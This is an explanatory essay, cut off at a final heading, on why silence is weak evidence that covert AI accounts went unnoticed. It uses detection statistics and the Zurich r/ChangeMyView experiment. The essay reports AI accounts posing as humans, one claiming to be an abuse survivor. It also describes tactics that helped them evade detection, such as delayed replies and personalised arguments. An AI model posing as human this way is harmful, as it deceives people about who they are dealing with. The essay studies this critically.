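# Why silence is weak evidence that AI deception went unnoticed

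## What is the difference between noticing an AI and saying so?

Researchers sometimes place an AI system among people and let it pass as human. The system may post in an online forum, join a group chat or exchange text messages with someone for a week. The researchers tell the people involved afterwards, or never. They do this because people may behave differently when they know a partner is a machine, and researchers often want to study how people behave when they do not know. The best-known case is the University of Zurich's experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView.

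Reports of such studies sometimes mention that nobody objected, and readers (or the researchers themselves) conclude that nobody noticed. But a record of messages shows only what people wrote, and someone can think "this is a bot" and type nothing. In some experiments, though, participants did fail to tell machines from humans, so the claim that people noticed a deception needs evidence, just as the claim that they didn't does.

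### From exposure to a recorded objection

Before an objection reaches a researcher, a person has to come across the machine's messages, pay attention to them, suspect that a machine wrote them, become confident enough to act, and say so. The remark then has to remain in the place where the researcher looks.

In an invented example, a researcher adds a language model called Marta to a gardening chat with six members. On Monday Marta posts a long, cheerful, perfectly punctuated message about tomato blight. Ana is on holiday and never opens the chat. Ben opens it but scrolls past the message. Chloe reads every word and believes Marta is a keen gardener. Dev thinks the message reads like a chatbot's, remembers that plenty of people write like that, and lets it go. Elif is nearly sure Marta is a chatbot but says nothing, for fear of accusing a real person. Femi writes "is this a bot?", gets no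 answer, and deletes the question an hour later. When the researcher downloads the chat on Tuesday, it contains no objections.

*Noticing* means coming to think, with any degree of confidence, that a partner or author may be a machine. Dev, Elif and Femi all noticed, though Dev only just did. *Voicing* means expressing that suspicion where the researcher can see it, so Femi's deleted message does not count. *Silence* is the absence of any voiced suspicion in the record that a study examined. The *noticing rate*, *a*, is the share of exposed people who notice, which here is three of the five who opened the chat, or 0.6. The *voicing rate*, *v*, is the share of those who notice that also voice their suspicion, which here is zero of three. The objections in a record depend on both rates, so a researcher has to know something about *v* to learn *a* from them. Elif kept quiet because of an *accusation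 cost*, which is whatever a person expects to lose by voicing suspicion, such as goodwill, standing, time or an account.

Real data show some of the same gaps. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a dataset and benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a survey of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% of whom recalled having been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. The researchers also showed 784 people in 49 countries hypothetical conversations and asked what they would say next to find out which it was. Only 30.9% of the responses asked outright. Another 18.0% asked about the partner's life ("Are you married?"), and 10.7% asked for some feat, such as a video call. The remaining 37.3% contained no explicit probe, partly because some participants did not follow the instructions. Direct questions were rarer in the dating scenarios, and the researchers suggest this is probably because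 asking risks offending a real match. The conversations were hypothetical, so these shares don't measure how often people voice suspicion in real ones. But a researcher who finds "Are you married?" in a real transcript can't easily tell whether it was a test.

People may also notice an AI early and still carry on a normal-looking conversation. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, recorded 200 people on video calls with AI avatars that had instructions to present themselves as human. Nobody warned the participants. Asked afterwards how long it took them to realise, 80.5% chose "less than 10 seconds" and 1% said they never had. Yet the calls contained about 13 minutes of talk on average. Hindsight may have shortened the answers, because the researchers revealed that the partner was an AI before they asked the question. They had also told participants to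 stay on the call for at least ten minutes, and they did not report how many people voiced a suspicion during it. One participant who ticked "over 5 minutes" wrote that the mouth and face had given the avatar away "from the very beginning", so this person seems to have noticed first and become confident later.

Other people act on a suspicion in private. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) treats more than a million checks of Twitter accounts on Botometer, a bot-detection service, as signs of suspicion. People could run these checks without commenting publicly.

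### A good eye and a high threshold

Psychologists analyse judgments like Elif's with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they name one of them. Suppose Elif reads 100 posts by machines and 100 by humans. She first notes her verdicts in a private diary, then decides which authors she would call machines in front of the group. Gus, another invented reader, suspects nearly everyone of being a machine.

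| Judgments | Machines called machines | Humans called machines | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elif, in her diary | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Elif, in front of the group | 37 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 1.99 | 1.33 |
| Gus | 84 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 0 | −0.99 |

The share of machines that a judge calls machines is the *hit rate*, H. The share of humans that the judge calls machines is the *false alarm rate*, F. *Sensitivity* is then

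d' = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve: z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.16) about −0.99. A d' of zero is chance. The *response threshold*, or criterion, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It is positive for someone reluctant to say "machine" and negative for someone quick to say it. The arithmetic assumes that posts of both kinds give rise to impressions of machine-likeness that follow two equally wide bell curves, and d' is the distance between their centres.

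Elif can tell machines from humans equally well in both rows. In front of the group, she doesn't name 63 out of 100 machines, because she speaks only when she is nearly certain. If she raised her threshold until she named just 5 machines in 100, she would wrongly accuse about one human in 7,000. Her d' would still be 1.99, but anyone who read only the group chat would think she misses nearly every machine.

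Gus shows that the noticing rate can mislead. He "notices" 84 machines in 100, as many as Elif does in her diary, but he cannot tell them from humans at all. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They had 786 people work in three-member text chats, some of which included undisclosed AI teammates. After ten minutes, participants labelled each teammate human, AI or "not sure". They called AI teammates AI 31.7% of the time and human teammates AI 27.6% of the time, which gives a d' of 0.117 with a confidence interval that includes zero. Nearly a third of the verdicts on AI teammates were therefore correct, but there is little sign that they were more than guesses. The chats did contain usable clues, since a statistical model using features of the dialogue identified the AI in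 95.3% of the groups with two humans and one AI.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, make the same distinction between information that is missing from a text and information that readers fail to use. Across two series of studies, more than 3,800 human judges saw pairs of answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model. When judges were asked to pick the AI's answer, their sensitivity (d') fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5, although a simple model using features such as typos and punctuation still sorted the GPT-5 pairs with 92.5% accuracy. Since every judge had to choose one of the two answers, reluctance to accuse anyone could not affect the results. The design therefore measures sensitivity well, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many of those judges would have spoken up in a forum.

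### Whether anyone raised the question

*Unprompted detection* is when people notice a machine without having been told that one might be present. *Prompted detection* is when people judge whether a partner is a machine because a researcher has asked them to. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) is a clear example of prompted detection, since the researchers told participants in advance that each partner would be either a human or an AI. The experiment by Yan and colleagues falls in between. Their participants chatted without any warning, but gave their verdicts in reply to a question that itself suggested the possibility of a machine. This kind of question is called a *suspicion probe*, and researchers usually ask it after a study to find out whether participants saw through the study.

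Prompting changes the threshold because it changes the odds a reader starts from. Someone who believes that one forum account in a hundred is a machine starts at odds of 1 to 99, and needs evidence 99 times likelier to come from a machine than from a person to reach even odds. A participant who hears that half the partners are machines starts at even odds, so any slight oddity makes a machine the likelier answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a version of this manipulation with language models as the judges. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80%, which should shift the threshold without changing sensitivity. For an ideal judge, moving from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds on every text by 16.

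A warning probably does more than that with human readers, since people who expect a machine may also read more closely. Either way, a hit rate from a Turing test does not apply to a forum whose members don't know a test is going on.

A machine that poses as a person deceives people about identity, while a false statement from anyone deceives them about content. Either can happen without the other. Marta may give perfect tomato advice while posing as a human, and a clearly labelled chatbot may give terrible advice. If Chloe writes "copper spray won't cure blight", the record contains an objection but no sign that she noticed a machine. Even if she had decided that Marta was a human liar, she would not have noticed the machine. What follows is about deception over identity.

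### Why the inference matters

Claims about undetectable bots depend on whether people who notice an AI say so. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) counts a covert system as undetected if it holds live conversations without triggering bans, moderator interventions or AI detection. A forum member who suspected a bot but said nothing would count towards the system's success.

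Judgments about a study's ethics can also rely on silence. Yan and colleagues write that "No adverse reactions were reported", and *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), in which 22 people texted for a week with a partner they did not know was an AI, states that "No adverse events occurred". Both teams debriefed their participants, and the second also had staff review the chats twice a day, so these statements rest on more than an absence of complaints. Researchers who run a field study and never tell their subjects anything may have to rely mostly on the absence of complaints to argue that nobody was harmed. That is weak evidence, since a person who suspected a machine, disliked it and said nothing leaves the same record as one who was content.

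The third use is legal, and here silence could support the opposite conclusion. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to design interactive systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context of use. *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces this wording from the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The only grace period ran to 2 December 2026 and covered the marking of AI-generated content by older systems.

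If no user has ever asked whether an assistant is human, its provider might argue that everyone must have known it was an AI, while a covert researcher would conclude from the same silence that no one knew.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the provider's version hard to defend. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But under them, the provider must show that the AI is obvious to an average member of the audience the system can be expected to reach, including children and older people where they are likely to be part of it. They confine the exemption to cases with "almost no doubt left", and add that knowing chatbots exist does not mean recognising one. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, as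 does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if users may take its replies for a human's. About nine in ten of the uncertain encounters in the *REALITYTEST* survey took place in customer service. The factors the Commission lists include voice, writing style, interface design and audience, but not a lack of questions from users.

Covert research is mostly exempt from this rule. The European Commission reads the Act as excluding systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for science, and gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. Research ethics standards and data protection law still apply to such studies, so ethics boards largely have to decide how much weight to give an absence of objections.

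## Did nobody notice the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to argue with members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million subscribers. Members post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to anyone who succeeds. The researchers wanted to know how often AI-written comments would earn deltas, and they told nobody on the forum while the experiment ran.

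*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft summarising the results, reports that during the experiment "users of r/ChangeMyView never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments" from the researchers' accounts. The researchers took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts, or botnets, "could seamlessly blend into online communities".

Members' silence shows that nobody noticed the AI accounts only if anyone who suspected a machine would have said so in public. At least one news outlet claimed more than the researchers had. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* said the researchers had observed that no member questioned the posts or suspected that humans hadn't written them, but the researchers hadn't asked any members what they suspected.

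### From a new post to an AI reply

Software first discarded any new post that required knowledge of events after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models, then randomly assigned the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models were given only the post. In the personalised condition, another model inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, so that the reply could appeal to that person. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

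For every post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The researchers reviewed the comments to make sure they were harmless. Each winning reply appeared under one of the accounts after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes and never less than ten. Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those modelled on the forum's successful comments 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters.

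This procedure probably helped the accounts pass as human, whatever its purpose. It kept the models out of threads where ignorance of recent news could have exposed them, and it prevented suspiciously instant replies. A human reader could also catch obvious slips, such as a comment that mentioned being a language model. Someone who ran thousands of accounts without such checks might be caught more often, so even if nobody had noticed the Zurich accounts, that would be limited evidence about whether large botnets escape detection.

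### How the experiment ended

The researchers contacted the forum's volunteer moderators on 17 March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a later analysis of the AI comments. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they informed the forum's members in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

The university answered the complaint before the moderators had told ordinary members about the experiment, so those members had not had a chance to report any harm from it. The moderators reported that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that in the university's opinion the project had produced important insights, the risks were "minimal", and suppressing publication would be disproportionate.

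Many r/ChangeMyView users objected once they learned about the AI accounts. The announcement drew about 1,500 comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, described the reaction as "collective outrage" on Community Signal, a podcast about running online communities. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

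### How many comments could people see?

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* put the number of AI comments at 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed worked from an archive of 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The researchers' draft counts posts instead of comments.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,061 posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* | Members' posts on which the accounts commented |
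| 478 posts | *Can AI Change Your View?* | Posts left for analysis after the researchers dropped those that had since disappeared |
| 1,783 comments | The Decoder | Everything the accounts posted in the experiment, over roughly four months |
| 1,532 comments | Jaidka and Ahmed | Comments in the released archive, from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads |

None of these sources explains the gap of 251 comments. Deletions may account for some of it. Hundreds of the comments disappeared from Reddit overnight after the story became public, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a reworded version of 404 Media's first report. The archive also covers five subreddits (individual Reddit forums), so a few of its comments may not be from the experiment. The draft's count of posts may be lower partly because the researchers wrote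 it while the experiment was, in their words, "still ongoing".

Neither total shows how many comments people could actually see, which matters more for the question of who noticed. The researchers began with 34 accounts. Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within the first two weeks, according to the researchers' statements reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Nobody else can see what a shadowbanned user posts. If the 33 accounts in the archive all belong to the original 34, at least 20 of them had been shadowbanned. Some of the 1,532 comments may therefore never have reached a reader who could have objected to them.

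The 13 surviving accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, against about 7,000 a day on the whole forum. If readers picked comments at random, someone who read 100 a day would have come across one of the experiment's AI comments about once every five to seven days. The archive holds 1,532 of these comments in 1,515 threads, so that reader would hardly ever have seen two in the same thread. To compare several comments by the same account, a reader would usually have had to follow it from thread to thread or open its profile.

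The shadowbans are also relevant to the claim about botnets. Administrata attributes them to automated spam filters, which may have reacted to new accounts or odd patterns of activity, regardless of whether an AI had written the text. They are therefore not evidence that any person recognised an AI. But the platform did stop 62% of the accounts, and the researchers left this out of the draft in which they suggested that such accounts could blend in "seamlessly". They based that claim on the 13 accounts that got past the filters. However, a botnet's operator could keep opening new accounts until enough of them got through.

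The timing of Reddit's actions isn't entirely clear. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) mention "some confusion over the order of events" and ask why Reddit left 13 accounts running until the moderators complained. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote only that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts", quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

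### Rule 3 and the missing objections

The researchers don't explain in the draft how they established that nobody raised concerns. They may have read every reply to every comment, or they may just not have come across an accusation. They don't say whether they checked the 583 posts they dropped from the analysis, or whether they would have counted a remark such as "this reads like ChatGPT" as a concern. They also could not have seen private reports to the moderators, who did not yet know about the experiment.

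The forum's own rules would have complicated even a thorough search of the threads. The moderators began their announcement by addressing readers who wondered how to discuss fake AI accounts without breaking Rule 3. They explained that comment rules generally don't apply to moderators' own announcements, and that "Rule 3 does not prevent you from discussing fake AI accounts" mentioned in this one. The section's heading, "Rules Clarification for this Post Only", limited the clarification to that post.

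The moderators would not have needed this clarification if members could freely call each other bots in ordinary threads. They evidently expected members to believe that Rule 3 prohibited such accusations, and they lifted it for only one post. So a member who suspected one of the Zurich accounts in January 2025 would have had reason to think that replying "you're an AI" was against the rules. A later reader would find no accusation if the member stayed silent for that reason, or if the member replied anyway and the moderators removed the comment.

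This is an inference from an exemption, and it doesn't show how large the effect was. The moderators didn't publish how many comments they removed under Rule 3 during those months, or how many of those comments concerned AI. Some members break rules, and not every violation gets removed, so widespread suspicion would probably have left some public trace, but a handful of suspicious members could easily have left none.

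Members could also report comments privately to the moderators. Undisclosed AI content broke the forum's Rule 5, and the announcement asked members not to report the listed accounts because the moderators already knew that every comment violated it. If dozens of people had reported the same few accounts between November and March, the moderators would probably have discovered them. The moderators learned of the experiment only from the researchers, which is some evidence against widespread reporting.

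Silence from the moderators would be stronger evidence that the AI accounts went unnoticed if the team had had time to look into every report. MacGregor said the team had recruited him partly because its report queue was getting so busy. He put the forum's traffic at tens of thousands of comments a day, well above the figure Ho reported, and doubted that the team could have picked out 1,700 AI comments over four months even if he had alerted it. But he also said the moderators were constantly shutting down other bots, so the Zurich accounts that survived the filters were apparently harder to spot or attracted fewer reports.

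### The future moderator who said nothing

Before he became a moderator, MacGregor himself had come across one of the accounts in threads he took part in, and he became curious about it. At first he took it for "some sort of foreign government misinformation campaign", but its comments didn't fit that theory. He told Community Signal that "I clearly identified one of the bot accounts as a bot account". He said he didn't report it because he wasn't a moderator at the time, and he later felt bad about not reporting it.

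If MacGregor remembers correctly, at least one person noticed and stayed silent. That fits what the researchers wrote, because he never raised his concern, but it contradicts PC Gamer's version, in which nobody even suspected.

But this is one man's recollection, and he gave it after the researchers had handed the moderators a list of the accounts. Anyone who learns that a familiar account was a bot may remember earlier doubts as firmer than they were. In the interview he didn't name the account or point to anything he had written about it at the time. He first suspected a foreign influence campaign, which people as well as machines can run, and the interview doesn't make clear when he began to suspect a machine or how sure he felt. He did tell the story as something he regretted, which makes it less likely that he made it up.

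One case is enough to contradict "nobody noticed", if it is accurate. It can't show whether ten members noticed or ten thousand.

Better evidence would be a reply or a report from those four months in which a member voiced suspicion of one of the accounts. The moderators cite none in their announcement, and neither MacGregor, in the interview, nor Ho mentions one, so the researchers' literal claim may well be true. The archive can't settle this, because Jaidka and Ahmed describe a collection of AI comments without the human replies. A proper check would need those replies, including any that moderators removed, and the reports that members sent in private. The comments under the announcement are weaker evidence, because anyone who wrote "I knew it" there had already been told about the AI accounts.

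Jaidka and Ahmed show that the comments contained patterns a reader might have noticed. They had a language model label each comment in the archive. About 67% of the comments referred to the other person's identity or claimed one for the author. About 93% contained disagreement or correction, 75% appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience. In earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum, most comments made no claim to authority. The archived comments were also fairly uniform in length, with half between 200 and 256 words.

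These patterns emerge across 1,532 comments, though, and a forum reader typically saw only one. Jaidka and Ahmed also compared the AI comments with older samples of human writing, and they leave a comparison within the same threads to future work. We therefore can't tell from these clues how many people noticed, but they make it less safe to assume that there was nothing to notice. Some of the same features would also have discouraged readers from speaking up. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account introduced itself as a male survivor of statutory rape. A reader who voiced doubts about that would have risked saying so to a real survivor.

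### Forums that forbid the accusation

Other forums state the same restriction more explicitly. Hacker News, a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, asks users not to post "insinuations about astroturfing, shilling, brigading, foreign agents, and the like". (Astroturfing is faking grassroots support, and a shill is someone who secretly promotes a product or cause.) Its guidelines say such remarks degrade discussion and are usually mistaken. The site asks users who are worried about abuse to email the moderators, who promise to look at the data.

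A moderator who writes as dang set out a serious case for the rule at length in about 2023. He argued that everyone has a "shill threshold", a difference of opinion beyond which they find it hard to believe the other person is sincere. A large forum contains so many opinions that some comment always crosses someone's threshold, so accusations would fill the threads even if nobody were cheating. In his experience most accusations turn out to be unfounded as soon as someone investigates, and he estimated that far more than 99% of them come from imagined abuse. People who are accused also feel entitled to hit back harder, and the discussion turns into a fight. He wanted users to report their suspicions to moderators because moderators can examine voting histories and access patterns that users can't see.

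His 99% is an estimate from experience, and he was writing about shills and didn't mention AI. It also depends on what an investigation can find. An accusation against a skilled manipulator who leaves no trace in the data would fail too, and the moderators would count it as a mistake. He acknowledged that some abuse of this kind must exist and that nobody knows how much. The problem is probably worse for AI text, because someone who pastes in generated comments by hand may vote and log in like everyone else.

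The rule doesn't mention AI, but users have applied it to complaints about AI comments. In March 2026, throwaway23293 complained in *Ask HN* that the comments were full of "random LLM bots". Another user replied by quoting the rule on insinuations and asking what good could come of posting about it. In a comment from about 2025, the moderator dang wrote that users may downvote or flag comments they believe to be generated, but that "calling out" the author was more of a grey area because there are many ways to get it wrong. The guidelines now ban generated and AI-edited comments, and ask users not to announce that they have flagged a comment. A user who follows this advice can be certain that a comment was AI-generated, and downvote or flag it, without posting anything in the thread.

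Science Forums, a much smaller discussion site, has a stricter rule that specifically covers accusations of AI use. The moderator swansont (2024) reminded members that accusing people of being bots or using AI was off-topic, and later added that such posts would go in the trash can. Members with evidence were supposed to report the post instead. In May 2025 swansont complained that the accusations rested on little more than unusual phrasing, which might equally come from someone writing in a second language or using a translator. He compared saying "You're a bot" to mocking someone for having an accent.

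The moderator swansont made that complaint in reply to a member called iNow, who had not accused anyone. Another member had asked whether it was acceptable to polish posts with AI, and iNow had answered that people should write in their own voice. Four months later swansont apologised for the misreading. In the meantime iNow had admitted that he was "sometimes damned sure" he was dealing with bots or pasted AI output. The forum's rule meant he could no longer say so in a thread, even when his certainty was well founded. The episode also supports swansont's worry, since even a moderator watching for false accusations mistook general advice for one.

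Such rules don't suppress every accusation. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) studies how readers accuse others of posting AI text, using 25 million comments from Hacker News and Reddit. But these rules do make the number of public accusations a poor guide to the number of suspicious readers. Suppose that ten people on a forum suspect the same account. Three accuse it in the thread, and a moderator removes their comments. Two email the moderators, one flags a comment, and four do nothing. Someone who downloads the thread later finds no sign of doubt, although six of the ten acted on their suspicion. On a forum without the rule, the same ten people might have left five or six public accusations. The voicing rate, *v*, would be zero in the first forum and at least 0.5 in the second.

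Access to the removed comments and private reports would reveal those six. But all six might suspect humans just as readily, like Gus in the earlier example. In 2026, dang wrote that when he looked into posts his team had classified as AI-generated, most of the users had relied on something like a grammar checker, which they didn't think of as AI editing. If r/ChangeMyView's moderators found ten removed accusations against the Zurich accounts, they would also need to know how many accusations a similar set of human accounts had attracted over the same four months.

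## How much can silence prove?

Suppose r/ChangeMyView's moderators searched every removed comment and private report from those four months and found no accusation against the Zurich accounts. That would make it more likely that nobody had noticed the AI. The size of the increase would depend mostly on the voicing rate, *v*, and on how many people read the comments, but also on whether something could have silenced all those readers at once.

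### One silent reader

Take Elif from the gardening chat, and suppose a researcher knows only that she read Marta's message and didn't object. If she didn't notice a machine, she had no suspicion to voice, so she was certain to stay silent. If she did notice, she stayed silent with probability 1 − v. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier her silence is if she didn't notice than if she did:

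1 ÷ (1 − v)

If *v* is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.05, and a researcher who started with a 50% chance that Elif hadn't noticed should raise it to 51%. If *v* is 0.9, the ratio is 10, and the researcher should raise it to 91%.

If *v* is zero, the ratio is 1 and her silence is worthless as evidence. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) illustrates this kind of case with Bertrand Russell's imaginary china teapot, which orbits the sun and is too small to detect from Earth. People will fail to see the teapot whether or not it exists, so their failure to see it is not evidence either way.

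The ratio is never below 1, so Elif's silence can't be evidence that she noticed. If a critic points out that she may have been too polite to say anything, that explains why her silence is weak evidence that she didn't notice. To show that she suspected something, the critic needs other evidence, such as her diary.

Historians face a similar problem when no document mentions an event. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* applies a method from the philosopher Timothy McGrew that uses three probabilities. The first is the probability that a given author would have noticed the event if it happened, the second is that the author would have written it down after noticing it, and the third is that the text would then have survived for historians to find. Multiplying them gives the chance that historians would have a record if the event happened. If each probability is 0.9, the lack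 of a record raises the chance that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79. If each is 0.67, that chance stays below 0.6, because historians would have a record of a real event only 30% of the time.

When an AI is covert, the question is whether people noticed it, so *v* includes only the other two steps. If 30% of the people who notice write something, and half of what they write is still there when the researcher looks, *v* is 0.15 and the likelihood ratio for one silent reader is 1.18.

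Second-hand silence is even weaker evidence. Milstead's main example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels, who argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian, never says Papias knew them. For us to have such a statement, Papias had to notice the gospels' standing, write about it and have his text survive, and then Eusebius had to notice what Papias wrote, write about it and have his own text survive. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.6, the silence raises the probability that Papias didn't know the gospels from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

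Anyone who concludes that no subject noticed the AI because a paper mentions no objections is reasoning like Cassels. For a suspicion to appear in a paper, a subject had to notice the AI, say so and leave a trace, and the researchers had to find the trace, recognise it as suspicion and report it. The Zurich researchers did state that nobody had raised concerns, which is better evidence than silence would have been.

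### Many silent readers

A large audience can make up for a low voicing rate. Suppose each of *N* readers notices with probability *a* and, having noticed, speaks up with probability *v*. Each reader then makes an accusation with probability *av*. If the readers act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is

(1 − av)^N

A researcher who finds no accusations can ask how large *av* could be before such a silence became surprising. The usual convention is to stop at the value for which silence would happen only 5% of the time, which is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − av)^N equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − av) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *av* is small, ln(1 − av) is very close to −av, so the bound on *av* is about 3/N. Dividing by *v* gives the bound on the noticing rate:

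a ≤ 3 ÷ (N × v)

The absence of accusations on a forum limits only the share of readers who both noticed deception and spoke up. It is equally consistent with half the readers noticing and one in a thousand of those speaking up, or with one in a thousand noticing and half of those speaking up, because the share is one in two thousand either way.

For the Zurich experiment, *N* has to be assumed because Jaidka and Ahmed count comments, not readers. In the table, *N* is based on the 1,532 comments in their archive, with either one or 20 readers per comment and no person reading more than one. The values of *v* are also assumed.

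| Voicing rate, v | Bound on a, one reader per comment (N = 1,532) | Bound on a, 20 readers per comment (N = 30,640) | Bound on the number of people who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.1% | 30 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 1% | 300 |
| 0.001 | none | 10% | 3,000 |

With one reader per comment, if one in ten of those who noticed spoke up, silence would be fairly strong evidence that few people noticed. If one in a hundred did, up to a fifth of the readers could have noticed. If only one in a thousand did, the formula gives a bound of 196%, which rules out nothing. Even if all 1,532 readers had noticed, at that rate there would be about a 22% chance that none of them said so.

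Having 20 readers per comment makes each bound on the noticing rate 20 times tighter. It doesn't change the last column, the bound on the number of people who noticed, because that bound is *N* × *a*, or 3/*v*, which doesn't depend on *N*. If *v* is 0.1, silence is compatible with about 30 people having noticed, whether 1,500 people read the comments or 30,000. Silence from a large audience can therefore support the claim that only a tiny share of readers noticed, but not that nobody did. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, says he identified one of the accounts and didn't report it. He could easily be one of 30 such people, or of 300.

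The true *N* may be lower than the table assumes. The shadowbans may have left some comments with no readers, and a regular visitor may have read several comments but made only one decision about whether to speak up. If only 500 different people read at least one comment, the bound at a *v* of 0.1 rises from 2% to 6%.

Borrowing a value of *v* from another setting is risky too. In the AI Security Institute's study of hypothetical conversations, 30.9% of responses asked outright whether the partner was an AI. Using that figure for *v* would put the bound on *a* at 0.6%. But the researchers had told those participants to find out who they were talking to, and no forum rule stopped them from asking. People who recognise machine-written prose may also differ from other members. For example, they may have spent more time on the forum and know its rules better. A researcher therefore needs to measure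 the voicing rate among people who notice machines on the forum in question.

### When one cause silences everyone

The formula (1 − av)^N treats each reader's silence as a separate piece of evidence. That is wrong if something could have suppressed every accusation at once. Moderators might remove all of them before the researcher looks, a filter might delete any comment containing the word "bot", or the researcher might search for the wrong phrases. Let *s* be the probability that something like this happened. If a share *a* of the readers noticed, the chance of finding no accusations is then

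s + (1 − s)(1 − av)^N

As *N* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but *s* stays the same. The chance of silence can't fall below *s* even if everyone noticed. So the likelihood ratio in favour of "nobody noticed" can't rise above 1/*s*, however many people read the comments.

The next table compares "nobody noticed" with "a tenth of readers noticed", with *v* set to 0.1. Each entry shows how many times more likely silence is if no readers noticed than if a tenth of them did.

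| Readers, N | s = 0 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 500 | 152 | 17.8 | 4.9 |
| 1,532 | 4.9 million | 20 | 5 |

Silence from 1,532 independent readers would have a likelihood ratio of 4.9 million to 1, but a one-in-five chance of total suppression cuts that to 5 to 1, which would move someone from even odds to 83%. Assuming twenty readers per comment, or a thousand, would leave the ratio at 5 to 1. If *s*, the chance of total suppression, is above 0.05, the 95% bound on the noticing rate disappears, because silence would happen more than 5% of the time at any noticing rate.

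It's hard to say what *s* was for the Zurich experiment. Rule 3, which members had reason to read as a ban on calling each other bots, probably didn't stop every accusation. To the extent that it only discouraged accusations, it lowered *v*, which a larger audience could still offset. The rule belongs in *s* only if the moderators removed every accusation before the researchers could see it. But *s* also has to include the chance that the researchers never searched the replies systematically. Someone who puts that chance at 10% can't treat the silence as evidence stronger than 10 to 1.

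Uncertainty about *v* has the same effect, because the members of a forum share its norms. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that *v* is 0.1 and a 30% chance that the forum's norms keep it at practically zero. For this researcher, the ratio can't rise above 1/0.3, or about 3.3, no matter how many readers from the same forum are added. The researcher would do better to find out what happens on that forum when someone suspects a machine.

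A big audience could also lower *v* directly, if each reader leaves it to others to object. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues in *The Duty to Object* (2018) that whether a person is obliged to object depends partly on what others in the group do. Her claim is about duty, but if people act accordingly, a reader who expects others to object may keep quiet. In an extreme case, *v* is inversely proportional to the size of the audience, so that there would be one accusation on average if every reader noticed. The chance of complete silence if every reader noticed would then level off at about 37% as the audience grew, and the likelihood ratio at about 2.7.

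### Missing evidence in geology

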